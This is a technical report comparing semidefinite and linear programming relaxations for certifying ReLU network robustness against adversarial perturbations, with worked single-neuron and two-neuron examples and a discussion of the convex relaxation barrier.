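# When semidefinite relaxations of ReLU networks are tighter than linear programming relaxations

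## The verification problem and its two relaxations

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set, not only on the inputs tested. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. A change too small for a viewer to notice can often make the network put a picture in a different class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Failing to find one proves little, because a better search may succeed. A proof can rule out all adversarial examples within a given distance of a particular picture.

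Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, classify the exact verification problem as NP-complete, and every exact method they review takes time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case. The usual alternative is to solve an easier problem, which may fail to prove a true property but never proves a false one. This can be a linear program (LP), which maximises a linear function under linear inequalities and handles each neuron separately, or a semidefinite program (SDP), which adds a single condition on a large matrix of unknowns and so links all the neurons. The SDP takes far more computation to solve but does not always give the better answer.

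### The margin problem

Each neuron in a feed-forward ReLU network computes a pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant called the bias. It then applies the ReLU function, max(t, 0), to get its activation. For one hidden layer with input vector x, weight matrix W and bias vector b, the activations are z = ReLU(Wx + b). A deeper network repeats this step with z in place of x. A final linear map turns the last layer's activations into one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

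Verification starts from an input x̄ that the network classifies correctly and a set of permitted changes. In the maximum norm, the set is a box in which each coordinate may change by at most ε, independently of the others. In the Euclidean norm, it is a ball of radius ρ, so the square root of the summed squared changes may be at most ρ. The two sets differ greatly in high dimension. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 coordinates, so a corner of the box lies at Euclidean distance 28ε from the centre.

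The wrong-class margin is a wrong class's score minus the right class's score. The margin problem is to find the largest margin over the permitted set. If the largest margin is negative for every wrong class, no permitted change can cause a misclassification. With ten classes, each image has nine such problems.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) set up the problem this way in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, and Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) keep the same form in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*. This report also treats the problem as a maximum, so relaxations give upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound is better. Much of the literature does the reverse. For example, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues minimise the right score minus the wrong one in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based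 Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, and look for a positive lower bound. Flipping the sign turns one version into the other.

The quantity to be maximised is the difference between two scores, which is linear in the last layer's activations because both scores are. The difficulty comes entirely from the ReLU equations. For a neuron with pre-activation x and activation z, the pairs (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy z = max(x, 0), but their midpoint (0, ½) does not, so the set of allowed pairs is non-convex. Over such a set, a solver can get stuck at a local maximum with no way to detect a higher one elsewhere.

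### Why an upper bound is enough, and what a loose one costs

A relaxation replaces the set of permitted values with a larger convex set. The larger set still contains every permitted input together with its true activations, so the new maximum cannot be lower than the old one. If the new maximum is negative, the true margin is also negative and the input is safe. This property is called soundness, and every valid relaxation has it, however loose.

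A crude relaxation can leave robustness undecided. Suppose the true worst margin is −0.4. A bound of −0.1 proves robustness, but with a bound of +0.2 we cannot tell whether the input is vulnerable or the relaxation is too loose.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared an LP relaxation with an exact solver on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1, the exact solver found that 14.45% of test images were misclassified or open to attack. The LP gave an upper bound of 17.24%, so about 2.8% of the images were robust but the LP could not prove it.

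That network had been trained to make an LP bound small, which favors the LP in the comparison. For a network of the same shape trained against actual attacks, the exact solver often reached its one-hour limit and could only place the true error between 16.25% and 34.37%. The LP could only guarantee that the error was at most 61.59%. Even if the true error was 34.37%, about 27 of every 100 images were provably robust but the LP could not certify them.

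A standard remedy is branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into one case where some neuron is off and one where it is on, relaxes each case separately, and repeats. It works well on many networks, but the number of cases can double with each split, so a tighter relaxation at the start saves work later. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, points out that loose relaxations also harm training. A network trained against an overly conservative bound becomes overly cautious, giving up performance for safety it may already have had.

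### The triangle LP

For a single neuron, let x now be the pre-activation and z the activation, and suppose we know bounds l ≤ x ≤ u that hold for all permitted inputs. If l ≥ 0, then z = x, and if u ≤ 0, then z = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and its equation is linear. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation.

The graph of the ReLU between l and u is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with those three corners. Three inequalities describe it:

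- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ x
- z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The last is the chord, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, the chord gives z ≤ ¾(x + 1). At x = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any z from 0 to ¾. The vertical gap between the chord and the ReLU is always largest at x = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). The triangle's area is |l|u/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter.

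*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced this approximation to help exact solvers, which are faster when they also have a linear approximation of the whole network. Used alone, it gives the triangle LP, which maximises the margin subject to the three inequalities on every unstable neuron, the exact linear equation on every stable one, and the box constraint on the input.

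No convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter than the triangle, since the triangle is the convex hull. Salman and colleagues extended this to every verifier that relaxes each activation separately, showing that such a verifier, whether it works with the LP or its dual, can do no better than the triangle LP with the same bounds l and u. To do better, a relaxation has to handle several neurons at once.

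### Where the activation bounds come from

The chord needs l and u before anyone can write it down. The cheapest source is interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the values entering a layer lie between the vectors l and u. To make a weighted sum as large as possible, set each value with a positive weight to its upper limit and each value with a negative weight to its lower limit; to make it small, do the opposite. With W⁺ for the matrix that keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ for the one that keeps only the negative weights, the pre-activations lie between

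W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Replacing negative limits by zero then gives the range of the activations, and the next layer can start.

When the permitted set is a box, these ranges are exact for each neuron in the first hidden layer, because some corner of the box attains each limit. In later layers the ranges become too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the neurons of a layer as if they could all reach their extremes together, which they often cannot.

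A small network shows how much this matters. Let the input x run from −1 to 1, and let the first layer compute a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x), which both lie between 0 and 1. A neuron in the second layer has pre-activation a₁ + a₂ − 1, which interval arithmetic places between −1 and 1. Since a₁ + a₂ = |x|, the pre-activation never exceeds 0 and the neuron is always off. With the interval bounds, however, the triangle LP allows the neuron an activation of up to ½. The first-layer chords give a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and a₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 and the pre-activation is at most 0, but the second-layer chord, drawn from −1 to 1, has height ½ at 0.

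The same inequalities can tighten the bound on the second-layer neuron's activation if we solve an LP for its pre-activation before bounding the output. The maximum pre-activation is 0, so the neuron is stable, and the bound on its activation falls from ½ to the true value, 0. Salman and colleagues did this for every neuron below the output layer in their test networks, solving two small LPs per neuron. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, which explains why most verifiers use methods that need less computation.

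Two relaxations can therefore be compared fairly only if both use the same activation bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues gave the LP and the SDP the same bounds on their four-layer network.

### Building the basic SDP

The SDP starts from a different description of the ReLU, one that involves a product:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z(z − x) = 0.

The product constraint forces z to equal either 0 or x, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. The three conditions therefore hold exactly when z = max(x, 0), so nothing has been relaxed yet.

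The bounds can also be rewritten exactly as quadratic constraints. A number x lies between l and u if and only if (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which expands to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The margin problem is now a quadratic program with a linear objective and constraints that contain products of at most two unknowns.

Next, give every product a name. Put 1, x and z into a vector v, and let P be the table of all products of two entries of v:

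| | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | P[x] | P[z] |
| **x** | P[x] | P[x²] | P[xz] |
| **z** | P[z] | P[xz] | P[z²] |

Every constraint so far is linear in the entries of this lifted matrix. The ReLU becomes P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ P[x] and P[z²] = P[xz], and the bounds become P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu. The objective uses only the first row.

The remaining requirement is that P be a table of products, so that P[x²], for instance, is the square of P[x]. In matrix terms, P must be positive semidefinite and have rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. The rank condition is now the only non-convex part of the problem. For example, the neuron from before can be in the states x = −1, z = 0 and x = 1, z = 1, whose tables both have rank one. The average of these tables has P[x] = 0, P[z] = ½, P[x²] = 1, P[xz] = ½ and P[z²] = ½. It satisfies all the linear constraints for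 l = −1 and u = 1, but its rank is two.

The last step is to drop the rank condition and keep positive semidefiniteness. This method is called Shor's relaxation and applies to any quadratic program. For ReLU networks, it gives the basic SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation for networks with biases and any number of layers.

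For a whole network, P has a row for the constant 1, one for each input coordinate and one for each neuron. The pre-activation of neuron j is a weighted sum of the values xᵢ below it, so its product constraint reads

P[zⱼ²] = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ P[xᵢzⱼ] + bⱼP[zⱼ],

which is still linear in P. The table also holds products of two neurons in the same layer. No ReLU constraint mentions those entries, and only positive semidefiniteness links them to the rest. The matrix grows fast. A network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, one of those that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, needs a matrix with 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries.

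The same quadratic inequality also imposes activation bounds on the hidden layers. The SDP has a finite optimum without these bounds, since the input box already limits the activations in every later layer. But when Raghunathan and colleagues left them out, the SDP failed to certify more than 90% of the test images.

This scheme can represent a Euclidean ball as easily as a box. The condition that the squared changes sum to at most ρ² expands into terms in xᵢ² and xᵢ, all of which have entries in P. Fast linear verifiers, which pass linear bounds from layer to layer, handle the ball less well because they enclose it in a box and derive their neuron-by-neuron bounds on the box. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute much of these methods' weakness against Euclidean attacks to this step. With n coordinates, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the center as the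 surface of the ball, and the resulting bounds can be worse by the same factor.

### Positive semidefinite matrices and Gram vectors

A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite if aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. For any three numbers a₀, a₁ and a₂, multiplying out (a₀ + a₁x + a₂z)² gives a sum of products, each with an entry in P. If P comes from a real x and z, this sum equals aᵀPa and cannot be negative, because it is the square of a real number. Positive semidefiniteness requires aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every P that the solver may consider and every choice of the three numbers.

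For example, the square of the combination x − t gives P[x²] − 2tP[x] + t² ≥ 0 for all t, and setting t = P[x] yields P[x²] ≥ P[x]². Together with P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu, this forces P[x] to lie between l and u, so the relaxation preserves the original bounds. Each choice of a contributes one such linear inequality. Because there are infinitely many, no finite list of linear constraints is equivalent to them, as *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) observes.

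P is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some vectors, one for each row, called Gram vectors. We write **e** for the vector that represents the constant 1, and **x** and **z** for the others. Then **e** has length one, P[x] is the projection of **x** onto **e**, and P[x²] is the squared length of **x**. The relaxation replaces numbers with vectors that may point in any direction.

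For example, the averaged table above corresponds to the vectors **e** = (1, 0), **x** = (0, 1) and **z** = (½, ½). Since **x** is perpendicular to **e**, its projection onto **e** is 0, as it would be for an input of zero. But **x** has length one, which allows **z** to have a projection of ½, while the real activation would be 0.

Raghunathan and colleagues interpret the constraints as spheres. The equation P[z²] = P[xz] makes **z** perpendicular to **z** − **x**, so **z** lies on the sphere whose diameter is the segment from the origin to **x**. The bounds confine **x** to a ball centered at ½(l + u)**e** with radius ½(u − l). For a given projection onto **e**, a longer **x** makes a larger angle with **e** and enlarges the sphere for **z**, which loosens the relaxation. Activation bounds tighten the relaxation by limiting the lengths of the vectors.

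If all the Gram vectors lie on the line spanned by **e**, each is a scalar multiple of **e**. Then P has rank one and describes an actual input and the activations it produces.

### What "tighter" and "exact" mean

One relaxation is tighter than another on a given margin problem if its upper bound is smaller. A relaxation is exact if its optimal value equals the true maximum. If the solution has rank one, the relaxation is exact, because the input that solution describes attains the bound. A positive bound alone leaves the verdict "undecided", but if the solution also has rank one, that input is an adversarial example and the verdict becomes "not robust".

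The literature uses "tight" in different ways. Zhang reserves it for the case where the SDP has a single optimal solution and that solution has rank one. This is because, when there are several optimal solutions, the common interior-point solvers converge to one with the highest rank, which gives the right value but does not reveal the real input. Whether the SDP has a unique rank-one solution depends on the network and the input.

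A relaxation is at least as tight as another on every problem if its constraints imply all of the other's. Neither the basic SDP nor the triangle LP meets this condition. Both include z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, but only the LP includes the chord constraint, and only the SDP has product terms and a matrix condition. For real numbers, the SDP's quadratic constraints imply the chord because they describe the ReLU exactly, but they no longer imply it once P may have rank above one.

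Raghunathan and colleagues present their SDP relaxation as tighter than earlier ones, and it was on the networks they tested. This does not hold in general, and they note that the LP is tighter for a single neuron taken alone. Batten and colleagues say the SDP can be looser because it lacks the chord. Maleki and colleagues therefore state that the SDP bound is guaranteed to be no larger than the LP bound if the SDP also contains the LP's linear constraints.

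## One neuron alone: where the linear bound wins

The smallest network on which the two relaxations can differ has one input x between l and u and one neuron with activation z = ReLU(x). The LP's triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, so the LP is exact for any margin that is linear in x and z, and the SDP can at best match it. How much looser the SDP is depends only on l and u.

### The curve above the chord

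Fix the value of x, which is the projection of **x** onto **e**. The sphere to which the product constraint confines **z** has its center at ½**x** and radius ½‖**x**‖. Its furthest point in the direction of **e** lies one radius beyond the center, so

z ≤ (x + ‖**x**‖)/2.

If **x** lay along **e**, its length would be |x| and the right-hand side would be exactly ReLU(x). But the bounds on x allow a longer vector, with squared length up to (l + u)x − lu. Inserting that length gives the SDP's upper limit:

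z ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

The SDP can reach this limit for every x between l and u, because the furthest point of the sphere also satisfies z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x. Zhang writes the product constraint as an inequality, ‖**z**‖² ≤ ⟨**x**, **z**⟩, as do Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*. The inequality adds the sphere's interior but does not change its furthest point.

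The square root equals |l| at x = l and |u| at x = u, so the curve starts and ends on the graph of the ReLU. The curve is concave because the square root of a linear function is concave. It therefore lies on or above the straight line between its end points, which for an unstable neuron is the LP's chord. The two coincide only if the root is constant, which requires l = −u and makes both limits (x + u)/2.

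The size of the loss depends on the midpoint m = (l + u)/2 and the half-width h = (u − l)/2. For an unstable neuron, the largest vertical distance between the curve and the chord is m²/(4h). For a stable neuron, the LP is exact, but the curve rises above the ReLU by up to h²/(4|m|).

In the first hidden layer, m is the pre-activation at the unperturbed input and h is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a given h, the loss grows from zero at m = 0 to h/4 at |m| = h, and then shrinks. At |m| = h, the worst perturbation brings the neuron exactly to its switching point, so the SDP does worst against the LP on neurons that are only just stable. It does best on neurons whose pre-activation is zero at the unperturbed input. Raghunathan and colleagues center the inputs at zero and leave out biases in their theoretical comparison of the two relaxations, so every neuron there has l = −u, the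 only case without loss.

### Five intervals in numbers

| l | u | Largest z, true and LP | Largest z, SDP | Largest excess of SDP over LP | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 1 | 25/24 ≈ 1.042 | 0.225 | x = −0.75 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | x = −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | x = 0.25 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.125 | x = 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

For input bounds l = −4 and u = 1, the semidefinite upper bound on the neuron's output z is (x + √(4 − 3x))/2. It peaks at 25/24 when x = 7/12, although the neuron's output never exceeds 1 for inputs within these bounds.

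The SDP does worse on the inactive neuron with l = −4 and u = 0, where it allows an output of ½ although the true output is always 0. The vectors **e** = (1, 0), **x** = (−1, √3) and **z** = (½, ½√3) represent an input of −1 with an activation of ½, and they satisfy the SDP's constraints. The squared length of **x** is 4, the most the bounds permit at x = −1. The squared length of **z** and its inner product with **x** are both 1, so the product constraint also holds.

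For the active neuron, with l = 0 and u = 1, the true activation at x = 0.25 is 0.25, but the SDP allows values up to 0.375. Batten and colleagues draw the region each relaxation allows on these first three intervals. They observe that for stable neurons the triangle shrinks to the ReLU itself, while the SDP region is exact only when l = u.

The third and fourth rows show that the SDP can be looser than the LP even when both find the largest z. On the interval from −1 to 3, both relaxations give the correct maximum of 3. If the input also reaches the scores by another route, so that the margin is z − ¾x, the true maximum margin is ¾, at both ends of the interval. The LP finds this value, but the SDP returns ⅞, at x = ½.

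If the margin depends on z alone, the SDP overshoots for an unstable neuron only when l < −3u. The curve then turns down before it reaches x = u, and its peak has height (u − l)²/(8|l + u|). The overshoot can be arbitrarily large. With l = −100 and u = 1, the SDP allows an activation of about 12.9, against a true maximum of 1. Azuma and colleagues prove that a single neuron's SDP is exact for bounds on the output if the midpoint of the pre-activation interval is not negative. The formula is consistent with this result and shows that the SDP remains exact beyond that range, down to l = −3u.

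### Stable neurons

If the bounds show that every neuron is stable, the network is a linear function on the whole permitted set. The triangle LP then contains the exact equation for each neuron and, over a box, computes the exact margin. The SDP cannot be tighter, and the basic SDP can be looser because it has no constraint setting z = x for an active neuron or z = 0 for an inactive one.

The basic SDP's looser bound on a single neuron can stop it from certifying a network with only two neurons. Let x range from 0 to 1, let z₁ and z₂ both equal ReLU(x), and let the wrong class have score z₁ and the right class z₂ + 0.1. The wrong-class margin is −0.1 for every input, and the LP proves this. But the basic SDP allows x = 0.25, z₂ = 0.25 and z₁ = 0.375, which gives a margin of +0.025. Because this margin is positive, the SDP can't rule out an adversarial example, even though none exists.

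Real networks contain many stable neurons, though how many depends on the training. Raghunathan and colleagues report that a typical input made about 20% of the hidden units switch in a network trained to make an LP bound small, compared with 75% in a network trained with a different bound. The share of stable neurons is one reason the LP looks good on some networks and useless on others. On one ordinarily trained network, Batten and colleagues found that the LP certified more images than the basic SDP at some perturbation sizes.

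### What bounds on the output repair

The calculation so far has used bounds only on the neuron's input, but the SDP can also bound its output. If the activation lies between 0 and u, the corresponding constraint is P[z²] ≤ uP[z]. For an inactive neuron, u = 0, so P[z²] = 0. The vector **z** then has length zero, and the spurious 0.5 disappears.

The same constraint does more than that. At the top of the curve, P[z²] equals P[z] times the square root in the formula, and this root always lies between |l| and u. The output bound therefore removes the curve wherever the root exceeds u, which happens when |l| > u. What remains is exactly the chord. To see this, write D = u(x − l) − (u − l)z, so that the chord constraint is D ≥ 0, and read each product below as the matching entry of P. Positive semidefiniteness gives D² ≥ 0. Now expand the square, replace xz by z², and use the bound on x in the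 form (x − l)² ≤ (u − l)(x − l). After division by u − l this leaves

u²(x − l) + 2luz − (l + u)z² ≥ 0.

If l + u ≤ 0, the coefficient of z² is nonnegative, so the inequality still holds when z² is replaced by its upper bound uz. The left-hand side then becomes uD, so D ≥ 0 because u > 0. For l = −4 and u = 1, the largest activation falls from 25/24 back to 1, and the upper limit at x = −0.75 falls from 0.875 to the LP's 0.65.

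If l + u > 0, the output bound does not cut off any part of the curve. The excess stays at 0.125 for the neuron with l = −1 and u = 3 and for the active neuron with l = 0 and u = 1. For active neurons, no output bound helps. Adding the chord itself as a linear constraint, called the triangle cut, closes the gap in all these cases.

Whether a published SDP benefits from the output bound depends on which layers it bounds. The SDPs of Raghunathan et al. and Batten et al. bound the input and every hidden layer except the last. Ueda et al. bound the last hidden layer in their quadratic program but not in the SDP they derive from it. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour et al., 2026) bounds all hidden layers, including the last.

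The last hidden layer matters because its activations enter the margin directly. When it is the only hidden layer, the first three formulations place no bound on any neuron's output. An inactive neuron with l = −4 and u = 0 can then add 0.5 times its output weight to the bound, unless something else removes the slack, such as a triangle cut or the deletion of inactive neurons.

The limits on the activations must also be clipped at zero. Raghunathan and colleagues print the interval recursion without the step that replaces negative limits by zero. If the recursion is used as printed, a hidden neuron with pre-activation between −4 and −1 must have an activation in that range, which contradicts z ≥ 0 and makes the SDP infeasible. With l = −4 and u = 1, an unclipped lower limit still keeps z from exceeding 1, but it no longer recovers the whole chord.

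An output bound with u = 0 also causes a numerical problem. Ueda and colleagues point out that it forces a zero onto the diagonal of P. A matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot be positive definite, so the SDP has no strictly feasible points, which the usual solvers rely on for stability. They therefore delete neurons known to be inactive before building the SDP.

Ueda and colleagues go further and recommend dropping the bounds on all hidden layers, because they found that this loosened the relaxation only slightly on networks with 20 neurons per layer. This is hard to reconcile with the near-total failure of Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP without those bounds. However, the networks differ in size and training, and Ueda and colleagues had already deleted inactive neurons, where the output bound has its most obvious effect. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that the bounds are unnecessary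 elsewhere.

### Taking stable neurons out

An inactive neuron outputs zero, so deleting it loses nothing. An active neuron is a linear function of the layer below, so one can substitute that function wherever the neuron appears. Batten and colleagues note that this kind of preprocessing gives the SDP part of the LP's strength, and that the earlier SDP work did not use it for inactive neurons.

Another way is to keep the neurons and correct their constraints. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) replaces z ≥ x with z = x for active neurons, and z ≥ 0 with z = 0 for inactive ones. The paper works with the dual problem, where the multiplier of an equality can take either sign. This freedom can only improve the bound, but it helps only for neurons that a preliminary calculation has shown to be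 stable.

Substituting active neurons is harmless when a single matrix holds all the products. But faster SDPs split that matrix into smaller ones, each covering two neighboring layers. If a second-layer neuron is replaced by a function of the first layer, the product constraint of a third-layer neuron contains products of first- and third-layer values, which no small matrix holds. Boyer and colleagues replace those products with linear upper and lower bounds. This makes the SDP smaller and faster but looser, and on a network with nine layers of 100 neurons it lowered the share of images that their method certified.

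### Networks that split into single neurons

The one-neuron result extends to any number of neurons that act independently. Suppose a network has one hidden layer with a diagonal weight matrix, so that neuron j depends only on input xⱼ, and the permitted set is a box, so that each xⱼ can vary without restricting the others. The margin is a weighted sum of the activations, so its maximum is the sum of the maxima of the separate terms. The LP is exact on each term, including those with a negative weight, for which only the lower edge max(x, 0) matters. It is therefore exact on the whole sum, and the SDP cannot improve on it.

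The basic SDP splits in the same way. None of its constraints involves the product of values from two different neurons, so the worst-case vectors for each neuron can be chosen independently around the shared **e**, and the errors add up. Ten neurons with l = −4, u = 1 and output weights of 1 have a true maximum of 10. The LP gives 10 and the basic SDP gives about 10.42. If all ten are instead inactive, with l = −4 and u = 0, the true maximum is 0 and the SDP gives 5.

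Azuma and colleagues use this splitting to prove exactness for a box input when the weight matrix is the identity. They use the condition that the midpoints are non-negative in their proof but omit it from the theorem. Without some such condition, the interval from −4 to 1 is a counterexample.

A second paper by Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, describes the splitting more generally. They substitute out the stable neurons, then draw a graph with one point for each unstable neuron and a line between any two that share an input coordinate. Diagonal weights are one case where the graph has no lines. In an ordinary fully connected layer, nearly every neuron depends on nearly every input, so the graph has no lines only if at most one neuron is unstable. The diagonal case limits what one can claim for the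 SDP more than it describes networks in use.

The conclusion that the LP wins requires both separate neurons and a box of inputs. In a Euclidean ball, the inputs constrain each other even if the neurons share no weights. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around zero, bound propagation encloses the disc in a square and gives the upper bound ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1. The SDP method of Chiu and colleagues lowers the constant from 1 to 1/√2, the smallest valid value. For n such neurons and a ball centered at zero, the gain is at most a factor of √n, so there is no gain for a single neuron, where l = −u.

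The conclusion also requires each neuron to have only one input. The triangle constrains an activation only through its pre-activation, which does not determine the individual inputs when there are several. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) proves that, with n inputs, the triangle can allow an activation above the limit set by the joint convex hull of the inputs and activation, with a gap that grows in proportion to n.

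For instance, let z = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ), with n even and each input between −1 and 1. Set half of the inputs to 1 and half to −1. The pre-activation and the true activation are both 0, but the triangle allows values up to n/2, while the SDP allows only 0. An input at either end of its range has a Gram vector along **e**, so the input vectors cancel and the sphere for **z** shrinks to a point.

This slack can affect the bound on a margin that also depends directly on the inputs, as it does once active neurons have been substituted out. The SDP can then be tighter than the LP even with a single unstable neuron. For n = 2 and the margin z + x₁ − x₂, the true maximum is 2, the SDP gives 4/√3 (about 2.31), and the LP gives 3.

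## How the semidefinite constraint couples neurons

Two neurons that read the same inputs have pre-activations that depend on each other, and the SDP keeps more of this dependence than the triangle LP does. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −ε and ε, and two neurons:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The margin to maximise is z₁ + z₂. A plot of the sets that the two relaxations allow shows that the SDP's optimum lies below the LP's. The network is small enough to work out both optima and the true maximum by hand.

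### The true maximum and the LP bound

The pre-activations are s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂. If both neurons are on, the margin is s₁ + s₂ = 2x₁. If only one is on, the margin is that neuron's pre-activation, and if both are off, it is 0. The margin never exceeds 2ε, and every input with x₁ = ε attains this maximum.

For the LP, each pre-activation runs from −2ε to 2ε, so the chords are z₁ ≤ ½s₁ + ε and z₂ ≤ ½s₂ + ε. Adding them gives

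z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½(s₁ + s₂) + 2ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The LP attains this bound at the input (ε, 0), where both pre-activations equal ε. The actual activations there are also ε, but each chord allows values up to 1.5ε.

### The SDP bound

In the SDP, the inputs become Gram vectors **x₁** and **x₂** of length at most ε, and the pre-activations become **s₁** = **x₁** + **x₂** and **s₂** = **x₁** − **x₂**. The single-neuron formula limits each activation to half the sum of its pre-activation's projection onto **e** and its pre-activation's length. Adding the two limits gives

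z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + ½(‖**s₁**‖ + ‖**s₂**‖).

The sum and the difference of two vectors are the diagonals of a parallelogram, and their lengths satisfy

‖**s₁**‖² + ‖**s₂**‖² = 2‖**x₁**‖² + 2‖**x₂**‖² ≤ 4ε².

One pre-activation can have length 2ε only if the other has length zero. The sum of the lengths is at most 2√2ε, which it reaches when both equal √2ε. Since x₁ ≤ ε, the SDP bound is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. Its error on this network is almost 60% smaller than the LP's.

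In the basic SDP, the two neurons constrain each other only because the spheres containing their activation vectors both depend on the input vectors **x₁** and **x₂**. Once the input vectors are fixed, each activation vector can move on its own sphere without affecting the other. The matrix P has an entry for the product z₁z₂, but that entry does not appear in any constraint of the basic SDP.

### The optimal Gram vectors

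To reach the bound, every step above must hold with equality. **x₁** must have projection ε and length ε, so it lies along **e**. **x₂** must have length ε and be perpendicular to **x₁**, so that the two diagonals are equally long. In a plane whose first axis is **e**, the solution is:

| Vector | Along **e** | Perpendicular to **e** |
|---|---|---|
| **e** | 1 | 0 |
| **x₁** | ε | 0 |
| **x₂** | 0 | ε |
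| **s₁** | ε | ε |
| **s₂** | ε | −ε |
| **z₁** | ½(1 + √2)ε | ½ε |
| **z₂** | ½(1 + √2)ε | −½ε |

The product constraint holds for both neurons. For instance, ‖**z₁**‖² and the inner product of **z₁** with **s₁** both equal (1 + ½√2)ε². The vectors do not lie on one line, so P has rank two. Any other optimal vectors differ from these only by a rotation around **e**, which does not change P. The SDP therefore has no rank-one optimal solution, as expected when its bound is above the true maximum.

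Averaging the tables of products for the inputs (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε), which both attain the true maximum, gives the same input vectors **x₁** and **x₂** as in this solution. In that average, however, **z₁** equals **s₁**, **z₂** equals **s₂**, and the margin is 2ε. The SDP reaches a margin 0.41ε larger by moving each activation vector along its sphere towards **e**, to a point that no average of actual inputs can reach.

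### What each relaxation allows at a fixed input

Raghunathan and colleagues compare the two relaxations at the input (ε/2, ε/2), where the pre-activations are ε and 0. The LP allows any z₁ from ε to 1.5ε together with any z₂ from 0 to ε. Its feasible set is a rectangle because the limits on z₁ depend only on the input, not on z₂. The largest value of z₁ + z₂ in this set is 2.5ε, while the true activations sum to ε.

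The SDP's feasible set at the same input follows from the parallelogram identity. To produce an activation z₁, **s₁** needs a length of at least 2z₁ − ε, and to produce z₂, **s₂** needs a length of at least 2z₂. The squares of these lengths can add up to at most 4ε², so

(z₁ − ½ε)² + z₂² ≤ ε².

With z₁ ≥ ε and z₂ ≥ 0, this describes a slice of a disc. z₁ can reach its largest value, 1.5ε, only when z₂ is 0, and z₂ can reach its largest value, about 0.87ε, only when z₁ is at its true value, ε. The largest possible value of z₁ + z₂ is about 1.91ε.

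### The convex relaxation barrier

Many fast verifiers do not solve the LP. They keep the exact ReLU instead of replacing it by a triangle, attach a multiplier to each equation that links one quantity to the next, and maximise the separate pieces. These methods still cannot prove a better bound than the LP's 3ε on this network.

For the two-neuron network, choose any numbers a₁ and a₂ and write the margin as

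(ReLU(s₁) − a₁s₁) + (ReLU(s₂) − a₂s₂) + (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂).

Maximising the three brackets separately gives a valid upper bound. Over the range from −2ε to 2ε, the first bracket is at most 2ε times the larger of a₁ and 1 − a₁, and the same holds for the second with a₂ in place of a₁. The third is at most 2ε times the larger of |a₁| and |a₂|. The bound is smallest when a₁ = a₂ = ½, where each bracket contributes ε and the total is 3ε.

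Salman and colleagues prove that this always happens. Each bracket is linear in the pair (s, ReLU(s)), and a linear function has the same maximum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull. Maximising over each neuron separately therefore gives the same result for the ReLU as for its triangle. The best bound over all multipliers equals the triangle LP's bound if both use the same activation bounds. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. The theorem covers any layer in which no two outputs depend on the same pre-activation, including sigmoid and tanh layers and max pooling over windows that do not overlap.

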